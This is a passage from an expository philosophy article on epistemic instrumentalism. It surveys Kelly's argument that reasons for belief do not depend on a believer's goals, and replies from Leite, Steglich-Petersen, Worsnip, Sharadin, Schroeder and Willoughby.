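Kelly also argues that the inference is invalid, by comparing it to a parallel argument about hearts. A person has a heart, and the aim of any heart is to pump blood, but it doesn't follow that the person has the aim of having a heart that pumps blood. People had hearts long before anyone knew what hearts were for, and if a man wants to die, his heart goes on pumping against his wishes. If belief has an aim in this sense, that aim is a function of the state of belief, whereas premise 1 is about the person's goals.

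An instrumentalist might object that a person's beliefs are more her own than her heart is. When she asks herself whether Russell was left-handed, she herself is trying to get the answer right. The objection has some force for people who are inquiring. Berker makes a related point about an example from the philosopher Stephen Grimm, in which a man idly and sloppily counts the motes of dust on his desk and concludes that there are eighteen. Grimm uses the example to show that even a belief about a trivial matter can be unjustified. Berker points out that the number arguably becomes interesting to the man once he turns his attention to it, and recommends using cases in which people form trivial beliefs automatically. Kelly's examples are already close to this, because he stumbles on the evidence about Russell without having asked the question.

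### Goals that a person merely might have

Another reply is to give up the claim that believers have the goal of truth. A theorist can judge beliefs by that goal even though the believer may not have it, just as a chess coach can judge moves by the goal of winning even when the player is trying to lose.

Kelly answers that a view which appeals to goals people merely might have is no longer a form of instrumentalism. Whether something is instrumentally rational for him, he writes, "depends on the content of the goals which I actually hold". He compares the case of morality. A theorist can assess how well a cruel man's actions would promote the goal of treating people justly, and could even define moral conduct as conduct that promotes this goal well. This wouldn't show that moral reasons are instrumental, because the cruel man doesn't have the goal. If merely possible goals were enough, reasons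 of every kind would be instrumental, since for any standard there is a possible goal of meeting it. An error theorist therefore cannot appeal to possible goals while saying that reasons for belief depend on goals and that moral reasons, if there were any, would not.

Worsnip considers a subtler version of instrumentalism, which may be the best available. It distinguishes epistemic reasons from reasons with real authority over what a person ought to believe. Someone has an epistemic reason to believe a proposition if and only if she would have an authoritative reason to believe it if she had the goal of truth. On this view, Kelly has an epistemic reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, but that reason has no authority over him until he cares about the answer. The view therefore fits what people say about the case while still making authority depend on actual goals.

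Worsnip worries that a reason of this sort may have little force. We could also define "counter-epistemic" reasons, which would have authority over someone whose goal was to believe falsehoods. The photograph of the one-way sign gives Kelly a counter-epistemic reason to believe that the street is two-way, and nobody would criticise him for ignoring that reason. If epistemic reasons have no more authority than this over people who don't care about the truth, the view barely differs from denying that such people have epistemic reasons.

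Berker suggests another reply to Kelly, which is to stop modelling the theory on instrumental rationality. A philosopher can hold that the goal of truth sets the standards for good belief without claiming that people's own goals give them reasons to meet those standards. Kelly's argument doesn't apply to such a theory, but anyone who adopts the theory gives up the attractive idea that following one's evidence is the same kind of thing as pouring a glass of water because one is thirsty.

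### Whether having a goal is enough for a reason

Premise 1 depends on the idea, which Berker calls outdated, that simply having a goal gives a person a reason to take the means to it. Stephen White argues against this idea in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020). If pursuing an end gave a person a reason to take the means, she could create reasons for herself by an act of will. Someone with no reason to memorise the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas, would acquire a reason to buy a copy simply by deciding to memorise it. White thinks that this conflicts with the role of reasons, which is to guide people when they decide what to do. He favours the view that whatever counts in favour of an end also counts in favour of the means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which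 button would do it. He ought to press it if desires set the ends that people have reason to pursue, but presumably not if ends have to be worth pursuing.

On this newer view premise 1 is false as it stands, because a person could have an instrumental reason to do something that serves no goal she actually has. A man may have a reason to see a dentist because his health is worth protecting, even if he doesn't care about it. Kelly's argument would then have to run as follows:

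1. A person has an instrumental reason to believe a proposition only if believing it would serve an end that she has reason to pursue.
2. People sometimes have epistemic reasons to believe propositions when believing them would serve no such end.
3. So some epistemic reasons are not instrumental reasons.

The revised argument depends on whether every truth is worth believing. It can't rest on Kelly's report that he doesn't care about Russell's handedness, since he might still have reason to care. Grimm finds it "deeply implausible" that utterly trivial truths have any such value. Even if they have a little, as an instrumentalist could insist, that would give Kelly only a faint reason to believe that Russell was left-handed, and the evidence seems to give him a strong one. The film example also remains a problem for the instrumentalist, because being surprised by a good film is worth something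 and believing the truth in advance would spoil the surprise.

The revision also takes away part of instrumentalism's appeal, which was that it explained reasons in terms of ordinary facts about what people want. Facts about which ends people have reason to pursue are not ordinary in this way, and if people have reason to pursue some ends regardless of what they want, there are categorical reasons after all. Müller and Díaz note that Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, who ties epistemic reasons to aims that people have practical reason to adopt, concedes that his view is harder to reconcile with naturalism.

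Berker's other complaint, that Kelly conflates instrumental reason with instrumental rationality in the strict sense, also applies to premise 1. The premise is hard to dispute if it is about instrumental rationality in the strict sense, since a person who doesn't intend an end can't be failing to intend the means to it. But on that reading, the instrumentalist conception is very implausible even without Kelly's examples.

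The detective who has strong evidence against the butler intends to have a true belief about whether he did it. Under the strict requirement, she is incoherent only if she also thinks that she must believe he did it in order to have a true belief. But thinking this amounts to thinking that he did it, so she already has the belief that the requirement calls for. If she hasn't yet drawn the conclusion, she doesn't see believing it as the way to the truth, and the requirement does not apply. So a rule of coherence between ends and means cannot explain why she should move from her evidence to the conclusion.

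### Whether anyone is indifferent enough

Premise 2 is that people can have epistemic reasons when no goal of theirs is at stake. A critic could deny that people are ever as indifferent as Kelly says he is, or accept the indifference but deny that any epistemic reason remains.

Müller and Díaz tested both parts of the premise in two US surveys of people without philosophical training, with 189 and 301 participants. Each participant read one of three stories. In one, Nancy has no desire to know the official drink of Delaware, but a friend she knows to be very reliable tells her excitedly that it is milk. In another, Francine walks past a sign saying that a family called Wagner gave the city a tree. In the third, Romy overhears two strangers settle a bet about the 323rd entry in the Wichita phone directory.

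Many participants didn't accept the cases as Kelly understands them. In each survey, about 58% rejected at least one of four statements describing the set-up. Participants most often disagreed by saying that the character prefers true beliefs to false ones about the matter, as 69 did in the first survey and 106 in the second. Müller and Díaz suggest that people may find such cases hard to understand, or may think that everyone has a standing preference for truth.

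These answers count against premise 2 less than they seem to. As the table of values shows, a preference for true beliefs over false ones gives Nancy no reason to believe that the drink is milk, since she could avoid error by having no opinion. Only 24 participants in the first survey (about 13%) and 61 in the second (about 20%) agreed with the more relevant statement, that the character has other goals that true beliefs about the matter would promote. A sizeable minority also denied that the character had reliable information, but this objection concerns the evidence in the stories rather than the character's indifference.

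Müller and Díaz then looked at the participants who accepted that the character had reliable information but no interest in the matter and no preference for true beliefs over false ones. Their agreement that the character ought to believe the proposition averaged about 5.5 in the first survey and 5.6 in the second, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was neutral. In the first survey, they agreed more strongly that she has reasons to believe it, averaging about 6.2. So participants who accepted that she was indifferent mostly shared Kelly's verdict. Müller and Díaz did not test cases like the film, and people's intuitions about those may differ.

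James Willoughby, an instrumentalist, argues in *Against universal epistemic instrumentalism* that people lack a relevant goal much less often than philosophers suppose. He discusses Côté-Bouchard's version of the film example, in which Max hopes to watch the finale of his favourite series that evening, but a colleague who thinks Max has already seen it announces that a character dies. A normal person in Max's position won't want to hurt his colleague's feelings by refusing to trust him. Even if Max doesn't care about that, he may want to avoid looking weird, or to get a promotion or an invitation to a party. Max would have to be a very strange person to have no goal that believing his colleague would serve.

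Willoughby adds that instrumentalism is a claim about what epistemic reasons are, just as "water is H2O" is a claim about what water is, so a single imaginary counterexample would not overturn it the way it would overturn a definition. He thinks that the stranger the case, the less we can trust our judgements about it as evidence against such a theory.

But Kelly doesn't have to rely on such strange people, because the goals Willoughby finds for Max are poorly matched to Max's evidence. Max would have the same reason to spare his colleague's feelings if the colleague had only been guessing, provided the colleague would be just as hurt. Max could also satisfy that goal by nodding and saying "Oh no" without believing him. These goals may give Max reasons to be polite, but they don't explain why a reliable colleague's word is a better reason for belief than a guess.

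The same thought supports a stronger version of Kelly's argument, which doesn't require anyone to be completely indifferent. He says that the evidence about Russell would give him the same reasons whether or not he cared about the answer. If epistemic reasons were instrumental, they should get stronger as the goal becomes more important, as reasons to act usually do. The courier, whose safety depends on knowing whether the street in Bakersfield is one-way, should then have a far stronger reason to believe that it is than a visitor with a faint interest in traffic. But they have seen the same photograph, and it seems to give both of them an equally strong reason to believe it. Some philosophers think that people need more evidence before they believe something when a mistake would have serious consequences. But this would make it harder for the courier to be justified in her belief, and wouldn't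 make her reason for it any stronger.

The remaining way to resist premise 2 is to say that Kelly has evidence about Russell's handedness but no reason to believe anything about it. Peter Brössel, Anna-Maria Eder and Franz Huber, in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* (2013), link Kelly's conclusion to his definition of epistemic rationality as tied to what the evidence supports. An instrumentalist can agree that the evidence supports the same propositions whatever a person wants, and still ask why an indifferent person should believe them. A definition can't settle that question. Brössel, Eder and Huber also note that Kelly mostly treats "epistemic reason" and "reason to believe" as synonyms, which makes the move from evidence to reason easy to miss.

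Some philosophers accept that indifferent people have no epistemic reasons, and Worsnip reads David Papineau as saying so at one point. This position is consistent, but it has an awkward result when someone believes the opposite of what the evidence supports. Suppose Kelly has excellent evidence that Russell was left-handed but believes, without any evidence, that Russell was right-handed. An instrumentalist who denies that Kelly has any epistemic reasons here can say that his belief is almost certainly false, but not that this is a reason for him to give it up. Adam Leite raised other objections on the instrumentalist's behalf, and Kelly defended his argument against them in *Evidence and Normativity* (2007).

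## Replies that tie reasons to the believer's own goals

The too-few-reasons objection, based on Kelly's cases such as the one about Russell's handedness, is that instrumentalism denies people epistemic reasons they plainly have. Adam Leite, in his 2007 reply to Kelly, doubts that people plainly have them. A photograph of Russell writing with his left hand supports the claim that he was left-handed, whoever looks at it. But Leite distinguishes what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe, and an instrumentalist can say that only the latter depends on the person's goals.

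### Evidence without a reason to believe

Leite thinks of an epistemic reason as a reason to do something, namely to form a belief. In a passage Brössel, Eder and Huber quote in *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, he writes that it would be pointless to take any attitude towards many propositions, even with strong evidence for them, and that he "can't justly be charged with irrationality" for taking none. He also accuses Kelly of begging the question by defining epistemic rationality in terms of evidence, since an instrumentalist need not agree that it is rational to follow the evidence when doing so doesn't serve the believer's goals.

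A person can have a reason to do something without being at fault for not doing it, as when a good exhibition gives her a reason to visit a museum. So although people plausibly aren't at fault for failing to form pointless beliefs, they may still have reasons to form them. Kelly's argument requires only that the indifferent person have some reason to believe. Brössel, Eder and Huber point out that Leite and Kelly both use "has reason to believe" and "ought to believe" interchangeably, which makes the difference between having a reason and being at fault easy to miss.

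Kelly answers in *Evidence and Normativity* that anyone who has evidence that something is true already has a reason to think it true. He imagines someone saying that she has overwhelming evidence for a claim but no reason to think it is true. This sounds paradoxical, but if Leite were right, it should sound no stranger than saying that she has a map of Wichita but no reason to use it. Kelly explains this by arguing that evidence is a normative notion, so when we call something evidence for a claim, we are already saying that it counts in favour of believing the claim.

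Kelly then asks what evidence could be if his own view is wrong. Leite needs a relation between evidence and propositions that is not normative but produces a reason once we add a suitable goal. Reliable correlation is not enough. Suppose a certain rash always accompanies a disease, but nobody has noticed. A patient with the rash wants to know whether she has the disease. She has no reason to believe that she does, even though the correlation and the goal are both present.

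Rudolf Carnap's work suggests a better candidate. He tried to define how far evidence confirms a hypothesis as a purely logical relation between the two. Kelly grants that such a relation might have suited the instrumentalist, but he thinks Carnap's project failed. Carnap's Bayesian successors, who represent belief by probabilities, define support in terms of the credences a rational person would have, so their notion of support is normative again. Kelly admits he hasn't shown that no suitable notion exists, but he thinks it is up to instrumentalists to produce one.

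### Support as a means to truth

Brössel, Eder and Huber agree with Kelly that evidential support is normative, but argue that it is normative only in the way that advice is, for people with a certain goal. They begin by separating three claims that Kelly conflates.

| Claim | Kelly | Leite | Brössel, Eder and Huber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief is epistemically rational if and only if the evidence supports it | Yes | No | Yes |
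| Evidence supports a proposition if and only if the person has reason to believe it | Yes | No | Only given the goal of truth |
| A belief is epistemically rational if and only if the person has reason to hold it | Yes | Yes | Only given the goal of truth |

They compare epistemic reasons to financial ones. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and has a one in 100,000 chance of winning $1 million. A buyer gains $9 on average, so there is a financial reason to buy the ticket, whatever anyone wants. This becomes what they call a de facto reason for a particular person only if she has the goal of making money. A man who prefers to give his money away is not financially rational, but he does what serves his own goals, and nobody concludes from this that financial rationality isn't instrumental. In the same way, the photograph provides an epistemic reason to believe that Russell was left-handed,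 but this is not a de facto reason for Kelly, who doesn't care whether he was.

The two kinds of rationality can therefore conflict. A husband has strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful, but he loves her so much that believing her faithful would serve his goals best, whether or not she is. If he manages to believe it, his belief is epistemically irrational but de facto rational. In another version, he cannot help believing that she is unfaithful and becomes depressed. He then represses the belief through therapy, though he still has the evidence. Brössel, Eder and Huber count this as de facto rational too. Kelly could agree that the therapy is rational, since it is an action, but deny that this makes the husband's resulting state of mind any more rational.

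One reply is that Kelly's sentence sounds paradoxical because truth is the default goal of belief, as it is of assertion. People sometimes assert things to comfort or entertain, but a listener assumes that a speaker is trying to say what is true unless something suggests otherwise. We likewise assume that someone who talks about her evidence wants the truth, and if she does, she can't have overwhelming evidence for a claim and no reason to believe it.

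If the default goal fully explained the paradox, the paradox should disappear once the speaker says she lacks that goal. It makes sense to say, "This ticket is an excellent investment, but I don't want money, so I have no reason to buy it." However, "I have overwhelming evidence that Russell was left-handed, but I don't care, so I have no reason to think he was" still sounds wrong. So the default goal explains less than Brössel, Eder and Huber need it to.

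Kelly objected that if merely possible goals are enough, reasons of every kind are instrumental. Brössel, Eder and Huber accept something close to this. They recognise a kind of rationality for every combination of goals, and they say that epistemic rationality could just as well be called "truth-rationality". This lets them classify epistemic rationality as instrumental, but it doesn't show that the indifferent person has a reason to believe, a point on which they side with Leite.

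They also need to show that following the evidence really is a means to truth, and here they turn to probability theory. Their argument has four steps:

1. The degree to which a person's evidence supports a proposition is her rational credence in the proposition given that evidence.
2. Credences are rational if they obey the laws of probability.
3. Obeying those laws is a means to having accurate credences.
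4. So believing in accordance with one's evidence is a means to having accurate credences.

Step 3 rests on a theorem of James Joyce. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that Russell was left-handed and 0.6 that he wasn't. This breaks the laws of probability, because the two credences should add up to 1. If we measure error by squared distance, her total error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever proposition is true. If she lowers both credences to 0.5, her total error falls to 0.50 in either case. Joyce's theorem implies that anyone whose credences break the laws could make them more accurate no matter which propositions are true, and that nobody whose credences obey the laws could.

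An older argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, appeals to betting instead. The person in the example would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if Russell was left-handed, and another 60 cents for one that returns $1 if he wasn't, so she would spend $1.20 to get back $1. But avoiding sure losses is not a cognitive goal, so Joyce's argument suits the instrumentalist better. Brössel, Eder and Huber add a similar argument for flat beliefs. They argue that one's beliefs will stay consistent as new information arrives if and only if one follows certain rules of revision, and beliefs must be consistent to all be true.

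The weak point is step 2, because the laws of probability are very permissive. A detective could be certain of every piece of evidence against the butler and still have a credence of 0.01 in his guilt and 0.99 in his innocence. Her credences obey the laws, and no other credences would be more accurate in every possible case. By the definition in step 1, her evidence supports his innocence. In Kelly's sense of support, the same evidence counts against the butler for anyone who has it. To capture that sense, an instrumentalist would have to add rules about what to infer from given evidence, and then show that those rules are also means to truth.

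### Permission to believe

A different reply is that evidence permits people to believe things without giving them reasons to. In *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen starts by noting that any evidence supports endless trivial truths. In an example he borrows from Daniel Whiting, someone who has evidence that the cakes are burning also has evidence that either the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and that no dancing monkey is singing the national anthem where the cakes are. Nobody could believe all such truths, and nobody ought to believe as many of them as she can.

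Steglich-Petersen concludes that the strongest general rule is that a person may believe a proposition if and only if she has adequate evidence for it. In his view, a reason counts in favour of a response, and permission alone doesn't, since people are permitted to do many things they have no reason to do. Kelly's evidence about Russell would then permit him to believe that Russell was left-handed without giving him a reason to, so instrumentalists would have no such reason to explain.

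They would still have to explain why people must not believe things without evidence. Steglich-Petersen appeals to coherence between ends and means. Suppose someone believes a proposition with the aim of being right about it, and thinks that relying on adequate evidence is the only workable way to be right. She is incoherent if she doesn't rely on such evidence. She can restore coherence by basing her belief on adequate evidence, giving up the belief, or giving up the aim.

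This leaves beliefs that people hold without any such aim. Kelly had argued that if belief itself aims at truth, this aim is like the function of a heart and isn't a goal of the person. Steglich-Petersen agrees that an aim of this kind is too weak to provide ordinary reasons for belief. But he thinks it can explain why an unsupported belief about a trivial matter is slightly defective, since evolution selected the mechanisms that regulate belief for their tendency to produce true beliefs. He says everyone's beliefs have this defect to some extent.

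On this account, evidence gives someone a positive reason to believe something only when she has a reason to seek the truth on the matter. Before spraying a chemical on a lawn, for instance, a gardener has a strong reason to find out whether it harms the environment. This gives her a reason to believe what her evidence makes probable, much as a reason to reach a town gives someone a reason to take the road that leads there. Her reason to believe is stronger when the question matters more and when the evidence makes the belief more probable.

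It follows that the courier who depends on the one-way street in Bakersfield has a stronger reason to believe that it is one-way than a visitor with only a faint interest, though both have seen the same photograph. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, defend this seemingly mistaken result by saying that people leave things out when they state reasons for belief. We mention the risk of a fatal fall as a reason not to climb without a rope, and leave out the aim of staying alive because it is obvious. With beliefs, we usually mention only the evidence and leave out the aim of truth. The courier and the visitor have the same evidence, so their reasons seem equally strong.

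Someone can normally reject an elliptical claim about reasons by saying that she lacks the unstated aim. A woman who enjoys getting wet can sensibly say that rain is no reason for her to take an umbrella. But a visitor can't sensibly say that, because she doesn't drive, the photograph is no reason for her to think the street is one-way. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper reply that if a friend recited endless trivialities, we could rightly object that we don't care about them. This seems true, but we would be objecting to having to think about the trivialities, and we could do that while admitting that we had been given every reason to think them true.

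### The unicycles in Mexico City

One of Worsnip's two objections to the permission reply is that considerations which make a response permissible can also be reasons for it. Tapping one's head in ten seconds' time is permissible simply because nothing forbids it. But when someone may become either an artist or a doctor, each career is permissible partly because there are good things to say for it, and these are reasons to choose it. Belief is like the choice of career, since believing a proposition is permissible only if there is evidence for it. So even if evidence never requires anyone to believe, it can still be a reason to believe.

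The other objection is that evidence sometimes does require belief. Usually, a person has never thought about the trivial truths that her evidence supports, and she is free to have no attitude towards them. But suppose someone shows her decisive evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City, and she considers whether this is true. She must now have some attitude, because if she fails to make up her mind, she thereby suspends judgement. Since the evidence is decisive, suspending judgement on the claim is as unreasonable as denying it. She is therefore required to believe the claim, although the belief serves none of her goals.

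Gilbert Harman introduced the worry about cluttering one's mind with trivial beliefs, but Worsnip notes that Harman thought it would be absurd to offer clutter as a reason not to believe something one is already considering.

Steglich-Petersen finds it arbitrary to limit the requirement to propositions under consideration, because people could then escape it by ignoring a truth. But many requirements can be avoided in a similar way. A driver can avoid having to stop at a particular red light by taking another road, but she must still stop if she comes to it. Likewise, it is not arbitrary for a rule about answering questions to apply only to people who are considering them.

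Evidential minimalists think that strong evidence always gives a person a reason to believe, at least when the person meets a few easy conditions, such as having the evidence and considering the question. *Against Evidential Minimalism* (2024) challenges this view with cases in which someone has strong evidence and meets all the conditions but doesn't form the belief. Worsnip's objection needs only one case, such as that of the unicycles, in which the evidence requires belief.

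Steglich-Petersen and Skipper discuss a similar case, in which a friend recites trivialities and the listener fails to believe them. They agree that something would be wrong with her, but they think the fault lies in her general disposition to form beliefs automatically in response to evidence. This disposition, they say, is useful on the whole but has failed on this occasion. Their account explains why her failure would be worrying, but it doesn't seem to explain what is wrong with her considered answer. If she thinks over decisive evidence and says that the question remains open, she has made a mistake about the unicycles, even if her disposition works perfectly the rest of the time.

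### Following the evidence as a policy

Instrumentalists can also concede that a particular belief serves no goal but appeal to the value of following evidence in general. Robert Nozick compared true belief to what John Rawls called primary goods, which are useful for almost any purpose. If following the evidence nearly always serves people's goals, that may give them a reason to do it every time, even when they don't care about the question. Worsnip finds this idea in Nozick and Leite, and Côté-Bouchard reads Kornblith the same way.

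An advantage of the policy reply over the permission reply is that it could explain why the courier and the visitor seem to have equally strong reasons, since the value of a general policy doesn't depend on how much a particular question matters. The policy reply also seems well suited to cases of indifference, in which the believer gives up almost nothing by following the policy.

But the reply has the same difficulty as rule-consequentialism, the moral theory that people should follow the rules that have the best results when generally followed. If only results matter, it is unclear why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would clearly have better results. Similarly, if reasons for belief come from a person's goals, it is unclear why she has a reason to follow her evidence when she can see that doing so will frustrate those goals. The film-goer who overhears the ending is in this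 position.

Suppose following the evidence benefits someone by 1 unit on 990 occasions out of 1,000 and harms her by 1 unit on the other 10. Always following it gives her a net benefit of 980 units. If she could recognise the 10 harmful occasions and make exceptions for them, she would get 990, so her goals favour a policy with exceptions. The strict policy is better only if she is bad at recognising them. For example, if she also mistook 30 beneficial occasions for harmful ones, she would get only 960.

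This is probably the best defence of the policy reply, because people who allow themselves exceptions are likely to make too many. Someone who ignores evidence of an illness whenever she feels it would be better not to know may well be wrong about when it is better. However, this defence makes her reason to believe what the evidence supports depend on her poor judgement. The film-goer can tell that learning the ending will spoil her evening, and the friend who reveals it still seems to give her a reason to believe that the film ends that way.

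Worsnip argues that the difficulty is worse for belief than for morality. Many people accept a moral ideal of not doing what would be disastrous if everyone did it. This ideal helps explain why someone should keep off a newly sown lawn even if one more person walking on it would do no harm. No similar ideal explains why a person who cares only about reaching her own goals should follow a rule that predictably frustrates those goals.

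McGrath draws a different comparison with morality, from Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that it is worth being moral. If Socrates could show that everyone has non-moral reasons to be moral in general, he might hope to derive reasons for particular moral acts from them. McGrath asks whether Kornblith can similarly start from a reason to care about accuracy in general and derive reasons for particular beliefs. The film-goer example shows how hard that derivation is.

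### Accepting that some people have no reason

Sharadin, who is an instrumentalist, thinks that attempts to find a reason for everyone have failed. He presents the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The reason to believe in accordance with the evidence is a reason for everyone.
2. It is an instrumental reason.
3. Instrumental reasons are never reasons for everyone.

Most instrumentalists have tried to reject the third claim, either by finding an interest that all believers share or by arguing that true beliefs promote whatever interests a believer has. Mark Schroeder has explored a version of the second strategy, on which beliefs are so interconnected that a false belief about anything could lead to a false belief about something that matters. Sharadin replies with an example in which he wakes up believing, on no evidence, that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday.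 The belief is false, and a colleague soon corrects it. All he wanted during those few minutes was a cup of coffee, and it is not credible that the weather on that birthday had any bearing on his getting one.

Sharadin therefore rejects the first claim and tries to explain why it seems true. People want the truth about many things, and true beliefs about many more help them get other things they want. So nearly everyone nearly always has a reason to follow the evidence. We treat this reason as universal because we almost never meet anyone who lacks it.

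This doesn't yet explain why philosophers still think there is a reason when Kelly describes an exception. Drawing on Sinan Dogramaci, Sharadin suggests that people evaluate one another's beliefs to coordinate on shared rules, which lets them rely on what others have found out. This would work less well if they excused everyone with unusual goals. He also thinks we should hesitate to call any case a real exception, since we could easily have overlooked some interest the belief would serve.

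The second answer has limited force against Kelly. An overlooked interest is likely to be slight and so would provide only a slight reason, whereas the evidence about Russell seems to provide a strong one. Some exceptions are also fairly common. People often learn things they would rather not know, such as the ending of a film, and these beliefs unsurprisingly work against their goals.

The explanation from coordination is stronger. If people would have come to treat evidence as a reason for everyone whether or not it was one, the fact that they do so is weak support for Kelly. But it doesn't support instrumentalism either, and Sharadin says he has offered no positive argument for the view. Someone who finds his explanation plausible still needs a reason to be an instrumentalist, such as Cowie's argument that opponents of the view must treat it as a coincidence that following the evidence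 is both useful and something people have reasons to do. Sharadin also acknowledges that instrumentalists who follow him seem to need the non-normative notion of evidence that Kelly asked for, and he leaves the work of providing one for another occasion.

Sharadin's position leaves most ordinary judgements about irrational beliefs true, because most people have goals that make those judgements true. He compares his position to David Sobel's suggestion that people think everyone has a reason to be moral because nearly everyone does.

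An instrumentalist who accepts that Kelly has no reason to believe that Russell was left-handed could borrow Steglich-Petersen's rule against unsupported belief. She could then say that Kelly would be doing something slightly wrong if he believed without evidence that Russell was right-handed. The person looking at decisive evidence about the unicycles is a harder case. If she suspends judgement, she doesn't break the rule, and if she has no interest in the answer, she has no goal-based reason to make up her mind. This instrumentalist therefore has to say that the person's refusal to draw the conclusion is perfectly reasonable.

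## Replies that appeal to lasting or shared goals

An instrumentalist who does not want to excuse a person for ignoring decisive evidence about unicycles can appeal to goals other than the person's current ones. Believing what the evidence supports might serve a goal the person acquires later or a goal of the person's community.

### Truths that might matter one day

Schroeder's suggestion that beliefs are interconnected is a version of the first idea. Müller and Díaz quote a passage from his 2007 book *Slaves of the Passions* in which Mary wants new shoes and does not care how many moons Jupiter has. Schroeder argues that a mistake about the moons might lead to others that keep her from getting the shoes, so her desire for shoes gives her a reason to believe any proposition only if it is true.

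Willoughby's *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2022) gives a simpler example. Someone who doesn't care what Delaware's official drink is might one day be asked on a quiz show, with a million dollars for the right answer. Willoughby adds that following the evidence usually has little downside and often takes less effort than resisting it, so even a slight chance of a benefit can be reason enough to follow it.

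However, this provides only a very weak reason for belief. Suppose someone has a one in a billion chance of ever being offered $1 million for correctly answering the Delaware question. If her evidence makes her certain of the answer, believing it is worth 0.1 cents to her on average. If her evidence makes the answer only 60% probable, believing it is worth 0.06 cents. The reason gets stronger as the evidence improves, as it should, but it remains very weak, whereas a reliable friend's word seems to be a strong reason to believe what the friend says.

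Schroeder replies that a reason can weigh more than the benefit behind it. According to Willoughby, Schroeder holds that reasons a person has just from being engaged in a task outweigh other slight reasons, and that anyone who has beliefs has such reasons to follow the evidence.

Willoughby objects in *Against universal epistemic instrumentalism* that slight chances of a benefit are everywhere. Ignoring the evidence might also pay off one day, for instance if the quiz show's answer card has a mistake on it, yet nobody thinks this is a reason to believe that Delaware's drink is lemonade. Schroeder therefore has to explain why a remote chance of a benefit gives us a reason to follow the evidence but not to ignore it. If his explanation is that believers have special reasons to follow the evidence just because they are believers, Willoughby thinks that the remote chance of a benefit adds nothing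 to it.

Schroeder could answer that he needs both parts, because the chance of a benefit makes something a reason and the task gives it weight. But then there should be no reason when there is no chance of a benefit. Willoughby imagines a version of the case in which Max's colleague tells him how a series ends. In this version, Max cares only about getting through the day and watching his show, and he knows that an all-powerful god will make sure that nothing he believes affects either goal. On Schroeder's account, Max has no reason to believe his colleague, even though her testimony is as reliable as before.

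### Goals that serve other goals

Willoughby thinks that instrumentalists have been wrong to look for a single goal, or kind of benefit, that covers every case. He begins with the many ways following epistemic norms is useful. Accurate beliefs help with almost everything people do, from finding food to judging whether flattering the boss will work. Following the evidence in low-stakes cases is practice for high-stakes ones. People also want others to trust them, and someone who refuses to believe that there is a cup in front of her will soon make others uneasy.

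These benefits don't yet explain why reasons for belief are so stable. Most instrumental reasons come and go. A stressed person may have a reason to take a walk in the afternoon but not at bedtime. If she sees a cat on the mat, though, she has a reason to believe it is there whether she is stressed or sleepy.

Willoughby explains this stability with the idea of an embedded goal, which is something that helps a person achieve many of her other goals. Health is his main example. Some people value it for its own sake, but it also helps with careers, love affairs and basketball. A person who doesn't feel like walking today still has a reason to walk, because her health will help her get whatever she wants next month. Her reason depends on facts about what it takes to achieve things, and these change much less than her moods.

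Some goals are more deeply embedded than others. Most people today have a use for money, but a prehistoric woman making a stone knife did not. She still needed resources, as almost any creature with goals does, so gathering resources is more deeply embedded than earning money. Willoughby puts following epistemic norms among the most deeply embedded goals.

A person can have an embedded goal without knowing it. A child playing a first game of chess wants to win, and castling early would help. In Willoughby's sense, the child therefore has the goal of castling early, even without having heard of castling. Willoughby can use this point to answer Lockard, who objects that young children and some animals seem to have rational and irrational beliefs but can't want their beliefs to be true, because they lack the concepts of truth and belief. On Willoughby's account, they can have accuracy as an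 embedded goal without wanting it, as long as it helps them get what they do want.

Embedded goals still don't give reasons to everyone. Willoughby describes a person in constant, extreme pain whose only goal is to end it as soon as possible, which only dying would do. This person has no reason to be healthy. Willoughby says something similar about an idealised Max, whose only goal is to believe that the character survived. If this Max ignores his colleague's word, he is epistemically neither rational nor irrational. We can judge him as if he had the usual goals, but his failure by that standard doesn't matter in itself.

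Willoughby answers the too-few-reasons objection by arguing that ordinary people nearly always have plenty of goals that following the evidence serves. On this view, philosophers who judge that even the idealised Max has a reason to believe his colleague are overextending a useful shortcut. People tell each other to eat vegetables without adding "if you want to be healthy", and they can likewise treat evidence as a reason for everyone without naming the goals it serves. Sharadin also says that people mistake a nearly universal reason for a universal one, and Willoughby adds an account of where the reason comes from. Kelly had rejected replies of this kind on the grounds that people in general share no cognitive goal that could supply such reasons. Willoughby agrees about goals that people consciously pursue, but thinks Kelly is wrong about embedded ones.

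The comparison with health also counts against Willoughby. Once we know about the person in agony, most of us can easily accept that she has no reason to eat vegetables. But when Kelly tells us how little he cares about Russell, the evidence still seems to give him a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. If we were relying on the same shortcut in both cases, we would expect to be able to set it aside in both. Willoughby could say that the habit of treating evidence as a reason is harder to suspend because the goal behind it is more deeply embedded. That might be true, but it is a psychological claim that needs support.

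A further difficulty is that ordinary people in ordinary circumstances don't always have a reason to pursue an embedded goal. Having money is such a goal, but suppose that, after all the shops and banks have closed, someone finds a banknote that will become worthless at midnight. Unless she collects banknotes, she has no reason to pick it up, even though money is generally useful. An embedded goal seems to give someone a reason in a particular case only if pursuing it in that case serves something else she wants. Kelly is an ordinary person with many goals, and he says that believing the truth about Russell's handedness would serve none of them. Willoughby could reply that each belief that follows the evidence strengthens a good habit, but one belief about Russell can't strengthen it much.

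### Why Willoughby gives up on universal reasons

James Bernard Willoughby's *Against universal epistemic instrumentalism* (published online in March 2023, in a journal volume dated 2022) argues against instrumentalists who say that following epistemic norms is useful to every possible believer. It objects to appeals to general policies on the grounds that if following a policy is useful on a given occasion, we don't need the policy to explain the believer's reason, and if it isn't useful, the reason isn't instrumental. The banknote example suggests that Willoughby's account faces much the same choice.

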